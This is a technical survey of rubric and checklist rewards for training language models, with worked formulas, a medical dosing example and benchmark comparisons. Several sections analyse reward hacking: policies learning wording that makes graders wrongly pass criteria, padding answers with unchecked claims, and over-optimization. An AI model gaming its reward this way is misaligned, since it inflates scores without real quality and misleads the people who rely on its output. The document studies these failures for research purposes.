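# Rubric and checklist rewards for training language models on open-ended tasks

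## What a rubric reward is and how it trains a model

A rubric reward is a score that a language model's response earns during training by meeting a list of written criteria, called a rubric. A human expert or another language model writes the rubric, usually for a single prompt, in which case researchers call it instance-specific. Most rubrics give each criterion a weight, so that a wrong fact lowers the score more than a clumsy sentence does. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric and consists of yes/no questions, usually drawn from the user's instruction. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method came into wide use in 2025 for tasks with no single checkable answer, such as medical advice, legal and financial work, research reports and instructions with many parts.

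The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models and set four requirements: the criteria must be explicit, have a clear structure, and divide quality into independent units, and a second evaluator must be able to check each unit and reach the same verdict. In practice, rubrics often don't meet the third requirement, as an example below shows.

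### Checkable answers and opaque scores

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses. Each response receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-reward responses more likely. Before rubrics, the reward usually came from one of two sources.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by running test cases on a piece of code or comparing a final number with the known solution. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to RLVR, because a fixed rule is hard to exploit and so allows long training runs. But a fixed rule only works for problems with clearly checkable answers, and it can't determine whether a reply to a frightened patient was complete, accurate and suitably urgent.

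A preference reward model can score responses on any subject. It is trained on many pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, in which a person or another model has picked the better one. It then gives any response a single score. That score combines accuracy, tone, completeness and safety, so nobody can tell from it which of them the response did well on. Wolfe adds that collecting the pairs takes a lot of labour and that the reward model can learn to reward length or formatting. If a policy learns to write longer answers because the reward model scores them higher, that is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving, or while harming, the quality that the reward was meant to measure.

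A simpler option is to ask a capable language model to rate the whole response from 1 to 10. Such a rubric-free judge needs no training pairs, but Wolfe lists known biases, including biases toward long answers and the judge's own writing. With a rubric, a language model still judges the response, but it decides whether the response meets specific criteria. This model is called the grader, though papers also call it a judge or a verifier.

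### The training loop

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the training-data company Scale AI, describes the five-step method that most later work starts from.

A strong model (GPT-4o for medical questions, o3-mini for scientific ones) first writes a rubric from the question and a reference answer, which is a trusted answer from an expert or a stronger model. The model is instructed to write 7 to 20 items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and each worded so that a non-expert could check it. Each item is labeled Essential (a fact or safety check without which the response is invalid), Important (key reasoning), Optional (a welcome extra) or Pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics were generally short. The medical set, RaR-Medicine, has 20,166 questions with an average of 7.5 items each, close to the minimum.

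Next, the policy generates responses to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and sampled 16 responses per prompt. The sampling has to be random enough for the responses to differ, because the algorithm learns from those differences.

The grader, here GPT-4o-mini, then reads each response. In the simplest setup, it checks one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the response meets it or 0 if it doesn't. Competent graders can disagree on these verdicts. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, two separate groups of physicians graded the same 82,500 criterion-response pairs. Their agreement was measured by macro-F1, which averages accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the responses. GPT-5.1 graded similar material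 more strictly than either group, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians.

The fourth step combines the verdicts into one number, and the fifth passes that number to the algorithm that updates the policy.

### From verdicts to a reward

Let $x$ be the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, and $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ the verdict on criterion $j$, either 0 or 1. With weights $w_j$ and $k$ criteria, Gunjal and colleagues compute

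$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

They call this explicit aggregation. The reward is the share of the available weight that the response earned, so it falls between 0 and 1 whether a prompt has seven criteria or twenty. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest form, in which all criteria have equal weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met.

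Some rubrics also contain criteria with negative weights, which describe things a response should not do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, keep these in the numerator and divide by the positive weights only:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, z_{i,j}}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is 1 when response $i$ matches the description in criterion $j$, whether the criterion describes something desirable or undesirable. A response that does everything right still scores 1, and one that mostly makes errors can score below zero.

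A third option skips the arithmetic. In implicit aggregation the grader reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its category labels, and returns a single rating:

$$r = G(x, \hat{y}, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

where $G$ is the grader and $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the texts of the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tune weights, and a grader could in principle treat one dangerous sentence as ruining an otherwise good answer, which a sum cannot do. Some of the transparency goes, however, since the rating no longer breaks down into verdicts that a person could inspect. Implicit aggregation is also cheaper. Sixteen responses and seven or eight criteria make roughly 120 separate verdicts per prompt under explicit aggregation, and 16 ratings under implicit. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric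 Rewards from Item Response Theory*, count the growing number of grader requests among the main drawbacks of judging every criterion.

RLVR drops out of the first formula as a special case. Set $k=1$ and $w_1=1$, and let the single criterion compare the response with the known answer $y$. The sum collapses to

$$r_{\text{RLVR}}(x,\hat{y}) = \text{match}(y,\hat{y}) \in \{0,1\}$$

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubric rewards generalise RLVR, which is mathematically correct. But RLVR is reliable because a program does the checking, and the formula doesn't guarantee the same reliability when a language model reads prose and decides whether it "explains" something.

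### A worked example

One question in RaR-Medicine is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg should receive in the first four hours of treatment for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His pH is 7.05 and his base deficit is 40 mEq/L. The reference answer multiplies base deficit by weight by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting too fast can do harm.

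The rubric for this question has seven items. For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the dataset's numerical weights with one value per category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The seven weights add up to 5.3. The table shows grades for four invented responses. Response A is complete. B gives the safe dose and the reasons for it but omits the step-by-step working and the optional remark. C gives the safe dose and explains the danger but includes no calculation. D calculates correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq.

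| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
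| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight earned | | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Reward | | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The order of the scores is sensible, but the gaps between them make less sense. C would treat the patient safely and D would not, yet their scores differ by only 0.04, because D gets almost as much credit for correct working as C gets for the right dose and the right warning. A response that met every criterion except the dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, the same as B, even though under the instructions to the rubric writer, a response is invalid if it lacks an Essential item. Yazdani and colleagues note more generally that different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward.

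Explaining why the correction is partial and mentioning the risk of overcorrection are nearly the same idea, yet together they carry 1.6 of the 5.3 points. The full text of the step-by-step item also requires the calculation "before noting the adjusted dose for safety", which D never does. A strict grader would therefore give D no points for that item, and its score would fall to 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

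All seven items, as scored here, are presence-based, meaning that a response meets them by including something. An absence-based criterion would penalise an error or unwanted content, for instance by deducting points for recommending 780 mEq. Response D misses the credit for the right dose but gets no further penalty for naming a harmful one.

The sign of the Pitfall item's weight has to match its wording. Gunjal and colleagues say that they phrase pitfalls positively, so that satisfying one adds to the score, and the table follows that rule. The item in the dataset is instead phrased negatively, "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of −1, which suits the formula with negative weights. On the dataset's own scale the positive weights sum to 22. B earns 17 of them and scores 0.77, while D earns 11, loses 1 and scores 0.45. If the negative wording were combined with the positive training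 weight of 0.9, D would gain 0.9 for leaving out the warning, B would lose as much for including it, and their scores would be nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.64.

Some rubric designs try to stop minor points from making up for a major failure. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but this minimum does not make any particular criterion compulsory. Lambert's slides for a course on training from human feedback show a rubric that separates hard rules, which a response must pass, from softer principles. In that example, the prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artefacts. Naming exactly five is a hard rule, and using engaging language is a principle.

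### From rewards to an updated model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that most rubric experiments use for the last step. It compares responses to the same prompt with one another. For each response it computes an advantage, following the notation of Zhang and colleagues:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The four rewards above average 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.23. A's advantage is therefore +1.37, B's +0.54, C's −0.87 and D's −1.04. The update makes the words of A and B more probable and those of C and D less so, and it clips the change in each token's probability so that one batch cannot move the policy far. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from the model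 it started as.

Response C gave the safe dose, but GRPO pushes its probability down nearly as hard as that of the response with the dangerous dose. This is because GRPO judges each response only against the group average, and C scored below it. In a lower-scoring group, the same text would have earned a positive advantage.

Zhang and colleagues point out another limit, which is that every token in a response receives the same advantage even though the grader produces seven verdicts. When training makes D less likely, it makes the correct formula less likely along with the bad recommendation. The model can learn to keep the formula and drop the recommendation only over many groups, in which the formula also appears in good responses.

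A criterion that every response passes adds the same amount to each reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. A criterion that every response fails adds nothing. Researchers call the first kind saturated and the second unreachable. If every criterion is one or the other, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Rewarding a response for avoiding an error and penalising it for committing the error produce scores that differ only by a constant shift and a change of scale, provided the size of the weight stays the same. Neither changes the advantage, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The choice between rewarding and penalising matters when someone reports the raw score or adds it to another reward.

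Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains on fixed pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, raising the probability of the first relative to the second without a separate reward model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes using criterion scores to decide which response in a pair is better. Responses A and D would make a suitable pair. Standard DPO would not use the size of the gap between their scores, 0.55, or anything the policy learned to write after the pairs were assembled.

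### Errors in the reference answer

The 150 mEq figure in the rubric came from the reference answer. If the reference had contained an unsafe dose, the rubric would have required it, the grader would have given credit for it, and GRPO would have raised the probability of responses that repeated it. No later step checks the rubric against the medical literature. A response that argued well for a different starting dose would lose a full point. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their rubrics depends on the quality of the references.

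Another published example, from their science dataset, shows that a reference may contribute little to a rubric and that an error in the question can easily carry over into it. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and also asks about "immulcifiers", evidently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The one-sentence reference answer covers only the first part. The model that wrote the rubric supplied the rest from its own knowledge, including an Important criterion (weighted 4 out of 5) that requires an explanation of how immulcifiers modify solubility. A policy that pointed out the misspelling without giving that explanation could lose reward.

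### Precursors and HealthBench

Researchers were training models from written principles several years before the current use of rubrics. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a short list of principles was the only human oversight of a model trained to be harmless. Lambert's slides describe two stages. In the first, the model criticised and revised its own responses using a principle, then learned from the revisions. In the second, another model compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward. The principles shaped the data, but the reward was still a single learned score. Shan and Shao note that a constitution is fixed before any prompt arrives, whereas an instance-specific rubric depends on the prompt. They also credit Rule Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues published in 2024, with showing that natural-language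 rules could serve directly as rewards for safe behaviour.

Evaluation moved in the same direction. Chen and colleagues sort the methods by how finely they divide quality. MT-Bench (2023) used a language model to give one overall judgement, G-Eval (2023) scored several dimensions, and TICK (2024) broke an instruction into yes/no items. According to Wolfe, no single paper introduced rubrics; prompts for model judges grew more detailed until they amounted to rubrics. Lambert dates the shift from using rubrics for evaluation to using them for training to late 2024 and 2025, when model judges and synthetic data had matured enough to support it.

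The new method's template was OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark, which HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* covered on 13 May 2025. *ClinConsensus* gives the counts from the HealthBench paper and public release: 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. The physicians had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and the project covers 49 languages and 26 medical specialties.

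Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, never zero, and a grader judges each one separately. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that penalties count in the numerator of a conversation's score, so the score can fall below zero, and that the overall result weights every conversation equally, however long its rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews with HealthBench rubrics, counted 41,180 criteria, of which 12,218 (30%) concern things to avoid. Physicians wrote about 85% of the 41,180, each for one specific conversation, and the rest came from 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share.

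OpenAI also used the consensus criteria to test the grader, GPT-4.1, and collected 60,896 physician grades on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a benchmark, but training demands more of a grader because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction the grader rewards.

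Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations as a test and drew training prompts from the rest. They also compared the physicians' criteria with model-written criteria for the same prompts.

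## Theoretical arguments for and against grading by criteria

The main argument for rubrics is that a grader can answer several narrow questions more reliably than one question about overall quality. A grader checking whether a reply recommends 150 mEq of bicarbonate only has to find the dose, whereas a grader rating the same reply from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters, how much each thing matters and whether the reply got it right, all in one step. With several questions, one wrong verdict also moves the score only a little.

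### How independent errors average out

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Response A truly meets seven of them and response B meets five. The grader gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, independently and in either direction. A response that meets a share $q$ of the criteria then has an expected score of

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

which is 0.66 for A and 0.50 for B. The errors shrink the expected gap from 0.20 to 0.16. The observed gap varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.134, and a normal approximation puts A ahead about 88% of the time. An exact count has A winning outright in 81% of cases, tying in 13% and losing in 6%. With 20 criteria, of which A meets 14 and B meets 10, the expected gap is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls to 0.095 and A comes out ahead about 95% of the time.

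An error rate of 10% is realistic for some graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5's grades differed from the vote on 7.4% of medical criteria. Grades from GPT-4o-mini, the grader that Gunjal and colleagues used, differed on 17.1% of medical criteria and 24.2% of scientific ones.

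Averaging alone does not make a rubric better than a rubric-free judge. A judge that picked A 90% of the time from an overall impression would beat the ten-item rubric above. The criteria also have to be the right ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult response pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time. With criteria it wrote from the prompt alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%, which is worse than chance. Letting it see sample responses before writing the criteria raised accuracy to 66.8%. But on a larger set of human preferences, criteria written this way did slightly worse than no rubric (64.7% against 67.1%).

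Shen and colleagues also state formally when adding criteria should help. In simplified form, their bound on the chance of picking the wrong response is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the truly better response, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the errors vary and how far they move together. The bound assumes that every criterion favours the better response at least slightly. The 42.9% result suggests that many model-written criteria don't.

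### When errors are correlated

The calculation with ten criteria treated each verdict as a fresh piece of evidence. If the errors on any two criteria have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ criteria are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, ten criteria are worth about five and 20 are worth about seven, and no number of them is worth more than ten. When all criteria have the same weight, strength and error variance, the fraction in Shen and colleagues' bound is proportional to $n_{\text{eff}}$, so the bound stops improving too.

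Near-duplicates are an obvious cause. Rewording each of the ten criteria to make 20 doesn't improve A's chances if the grader makes the same mistake on both versions. The bicarbonate rubric had one such pair, the explanation of partial correction and the warning about overcorrection. Shen and colleagues' method splits broad criteria and removes duplicates, and it reached 70.0% on JudgeBench with equal weights. Weights that correct for correlation raised that to 73.3%.

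Another cause is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the verdicts on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses a separate request for each criterion to avoid this, while Mahmoud and colleagues had the grader return all its verdicts in one call. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 language models scoring essays, the correlation attributed to halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Whether the models showed more or less halo than human raters depended on how the audit calibrated the comparison.

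Yazdani and colleagues estimated each response's overall quality and found that it explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. This is somewhat reassuring, because good responses tend to meet many criteria and dependence due to quality is legitimate. However, the quality estimate comes from the verdicts themselves, so a halo effect that raised all of them would be indistinguishable from quality.

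Separate requests can't remove an error that the grader shares with the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and so overrate models less accurate than themselves. Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), errors had an average correlation of 0.39 across nine models, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges.

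Longer rubrics also improve measured accuracy far less than independence between criteria would predict. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on judging generated images and other multimodal output, reports 69.8% accuracy with one criterion and 74.4% with 20. Twenty independent criteria, each as informative as the first, would reach about 99%. Correlation between criteria explains only part of the gap, because the later criteria were also less informative than the first.

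### Errors that training seeks out

Random grading errors favour different responses each time, so they largely cancel over many updates, but errors triggered by a particular wording do not. The policy learns to drop phrases that the grader wrongly fails and repeat those it wrongly passes, so training accumulates false passes even when the grader's errors start out balanced. Often they are unbalanced from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, before any rubric training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria on science questions and wrongly failed 4.4%.

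Suppose response B now contains wording that makes the grader pass three of its five unmet criteria every time. B's expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.77, above A's 0.66. Doubling the number of criteria in the same proportions makes B even more likely to wrongly outscore A.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a fixed rubric makes such shortcuts easier to learn because meeting the same criterion earns the same reward at every step. Many rubrics also reuse generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. Yang, Guo and colleagues connect this to over-optimization, which Gao and colleagues had earlier studied in learned reward models, where true quality rose and then fell as training continued to raise the reward.

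### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Chasing the Tail* which reward errors do the most harm. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues whose GRPO notation appears above.) They call the imperfect reward used in training the proxy, and write it as a function $f$ of the true reward. The policy maximises the proxy minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model.

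Their theorem assumes that the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in true reward, which amounts to scoring each response by its percentile. It also assumes that the proxy has the same spread, so that it can put responses in the wrong order but can't stretch or compress the scale. Then the trained policy's drift doesn't depend on which mistakes the proxy makes, and its expected true reward is a weighted average of true quality:

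$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,\omega(u)\,du, \qquad \omega(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

Here $t(u)$, the inverse of $f$, is the true quality of a response with proxy score $u$, and the weights $\omega(u)$ integrate to 1. The exponential term gives high-scoring responses nearly all the weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response with the top proxy score gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with the bottom score. A perfect proxy then gives an expected true reward of 0.90. This is still 0.90 after rounding if the proxy reverses the order of the worst half of responses, but falls to 0.60 if it reverses the order of the best half.

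The assumptions leave out some important errors. Because $f$ depends only on true quality, the theorem can't describe a grader that prefers the longer of two equally good answers. A rubric of ten equal yes/no criteria doesn't fit the model exactly, since it has only 11 possible scores and produces many ties. The result also applies to any proxy reward. Chen and colleagues' survey cites it first as a reason why single-score reward models fail and later as a limit on rubrics. Only the second use bears on whether rubrics work, because the theorem doesn't show that a rubric ranks the best responses more accurately than a single-score model does.

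Zhang and colleagues use experiments to argue for rubrics. Excellent responses are rare in the starting model's own output, so they have to come from stronger models. A preference reward model trained on those responses may learn to reward the stronger model's style, which a rubric can leave out.

In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. In each round, the current rubric scores a pool of candidate responses, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and revises the rubric to separate them. In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging, which only one of them mentioned, and made several other changes. The new scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

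The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, the finished model built on the same base, as judged by GPT-4.1. The stronger source is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the weaker is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Training signal | General win rate | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on strong responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
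| Preference reward model, policy's own responses | – | 26.8% | 0.304 | – |
| Preference reward model, own and strong responses | – | 30.7% | 0.303 | – |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair, weaker source | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair, stronger source | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined on four pairs, stronger source | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
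| Refined on four pairs, 16 models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Refining the rubrics made a large difference. The initial medical rubric had a lower win rate than both preference reward models in the comparison, and only the refined rubrics clearly beat them on HealthBench. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric or on a rubric refined with one pair of responses peaked early and then got worse. The more refined rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 was deliberately used both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, in order to isolate the effect of refinement. The HealthBench scores are therefore more independent evidence than the win rates.

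The experimental results are less closely tied to the theorem. On pairs of good responses, agreement with GPT-4.1's preference rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 49.2% after refinement with four pairs of strong responses, counting ties as errors. Drawing the pairs from 16 models lowered agreement to 47.9% but produced a better policy. Accuracy on weaker responses also improved, from 66.2% to 69.8%, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of greater accuracy on good responses.

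When Shen and colleagues retested the method with GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 67.6% on JudgeBench, barely above ordinary criteria written by looking at sample responses. On the human preferences it scored 66.4%, slightly below GPT-4o with no rubric. The method's advantage may therefore not hold in every setting, although Shen and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and judging accuracy is not the same as training value.

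### What a rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader would reward only what the rubric names. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this creates a bias, because an author can list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but can't list every way it could be misleading, bloated, off-topic or subtly false. In the bicarbonate example, a deduction for 780 mEq would penalize the obvious mistake, but not a response that instead recommends the wrong drug, invents a drug interaction or puts the dose after ten paragraphs of background.

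Suppose a policy can add a sentence that has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.1 and a 30% chance of being false. If no criterion covers the false claim, adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.01. A penalty of just over 0.03 per false claim would remove the incentive if the rubric covered every such claim. If it covered only one in 20, the penalty would have to be about 0.67, nearly as much as seven criteria are worth. Adding more criteria of the "mentions X" kind would only increase the incentive to write more.

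If a rubric included a general criterion such as "contains no factual errors", the grader would have to check every claim in the response, which brings back the broad judgement that the rubric was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tell the rubric writer that "the response must be accurate" is too vague, and that a grader must be able to verify each criterion without an external search. Both rules make verdicts more consistent and favour criteria about what a response includes.

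Refining a rubric on strong responses may not correct this. In Zhang and colleagues' medical rubrics, the most common change, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification. New penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6% of changes, and they came more often from comparing weaker responses. Two excellent answers are unlikely to contain the mistakes a small model will make during training, so a rubric writer comparing them has little reason to forbid those mistakes.

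Chen and colleagues cite a more general limit. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2025 that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true reward has no correlation with the rubric's score. The theorem doesn't show that such a reward resembles anything people want, and it is more relevant to one rubric applied across many tasks than to instance-specific rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' argument applies even to a rubric written for a single prompt. Most of the weight in the rubrics they examined was on things to include, which they present as a plausible but unproven cause of the quality losses they observed. They suggest testing this by reweighting the criteria or adding targeted penalties.

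## Training experiments against preference reward models

A rubric can leave out something important, but preference reward models also have weaknesses. The most direct way to compare the two is to train the same policy with each. Gunjal and colleagues' experiments don't include this comparison because none of their baselines uses a preference reward model.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in detail. Its method is called Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), but it uses DPO on fixed pairs of responses instead of an online algorithm such as GRPO.

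### How RLCF turns instructions into training pairs

The instructions in the WildChecklists dataset come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and language models. For each of 130,000 instructions, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote responses of varying quality. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read these responses and wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. It phrased each item as a yes/no question and gave it a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

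Every checklist also contains one universal item, weighted 100, which requires the response to answer directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone. The team added it because, in early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The 72B model graded both on every item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 sampled grades to reduce noise. Language models are poor at checks such as counting letters, so the 72B model also wrote a verification program whenever it was confident that code could settle an item exactly. If $\bar g_j$ is the average grade on item $j$ and $v_j$ is the program's result, either 0 or 100, the item score is

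$$s_j = \begin{cases}\frac{1}{2}(\bar g_j + v_j) & \text{if item } j \text{ has a program}\\ \bar g_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A response with two commas instead of the required three might still get 80 from the grader, but the program would give it 0, which would reduce the item score to 40. The response's total is the weighted average of its item scores.

The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and used the response with the higher total as the chosen one in DPO. This filter removes pairs with similar scores on every item, but it can keep pairs with nearly equal totals. If one response scores 90 and 20 on two equally weighted items and the other scores 20 and 91, they differ by 71 points on one item but by only half a point overall, and DPO still trains the policy to prefer the second.

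For comparison, two preference reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, chose between responses from the same policy. The team again kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences. In another run, the 72B model scored each response 25 times, as before, with nearly the same grading prompt but no checklist.

### Consistent gains without a win on every benchmark

Three of the five benchmarks test whether a response follows detailed instructions. IFEval mostly tests formatting, InFoBench breaks open-ended instructions into requirements, and FollowBench reports a hard satisfaction rate, which is how often a response meets every constraint in the instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more natural user requests and report how often a judge prefers the response over a reference model's.

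| Benchmark | Starting model | RLCF | Skywork-27B | ArmoRM | 72B judge, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
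| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

The IFEval rows give the share of prompts for which the response met every instruction. The loose version makes minor corrections to the response before checking it.

These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Checklists helped more consistently than the preference reward models, which raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. RLCF is the only reward in the table that never lowers a score, but Skywork beats it on Arena-Hard and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM is also slightly ahead. Some of RLCF's gains are small. Its strict IFEval score rises by 0.1, and Viswanathan and colleagues attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise.

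The choice of benchmarks also favours checklists. RLCF trains a policy to meet listed requirements, and the three benchmarks where it came first count how many requirements a response meets. Following a user's constraints is valuable, but a response that does it better isn't necessarily better overall. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole responses, and Skywork did best on both. Some of that lead could come from Skywork and the benchmarks' judges both favouring long or heavily formatted answers. Controlling for length roughly halves Skywork's advantage over RLCF on AlpacaEval, from 8.6 points to 4.4.

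On FollowBench, RLCF helped most with content constraints, which limit what counts as a valid answer, such as a requirement to consider inflation when explaining how economic data affects interest rates. The hard satisfaction rate on these constraints rose from 60.0 to 66.4 with RLCF, but fell to 52.8 with Skywork and 58.4 with ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues speculate that checklists encourage a policy to attend to the whole instruction, while other rewards may let it attend to only part.

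### How much the larger grader explains

The checklist grader has 72 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Skywork and nine times as many as ArmoRM. The same model also wrote the checklists, so a policy trained with RLCF had more access to a stronger model than one trained with either preference reward model.

The rubric-free run partly controls for this. Training with the 72B judge but no checklist lowered every score in the table except style-controlled Arena-Hard. Verification programs don't explain the whole difference, since RLCF without them scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points more than the same judge without a checklist. These results are good evidence that a checklist improves the training signal from a given judge.

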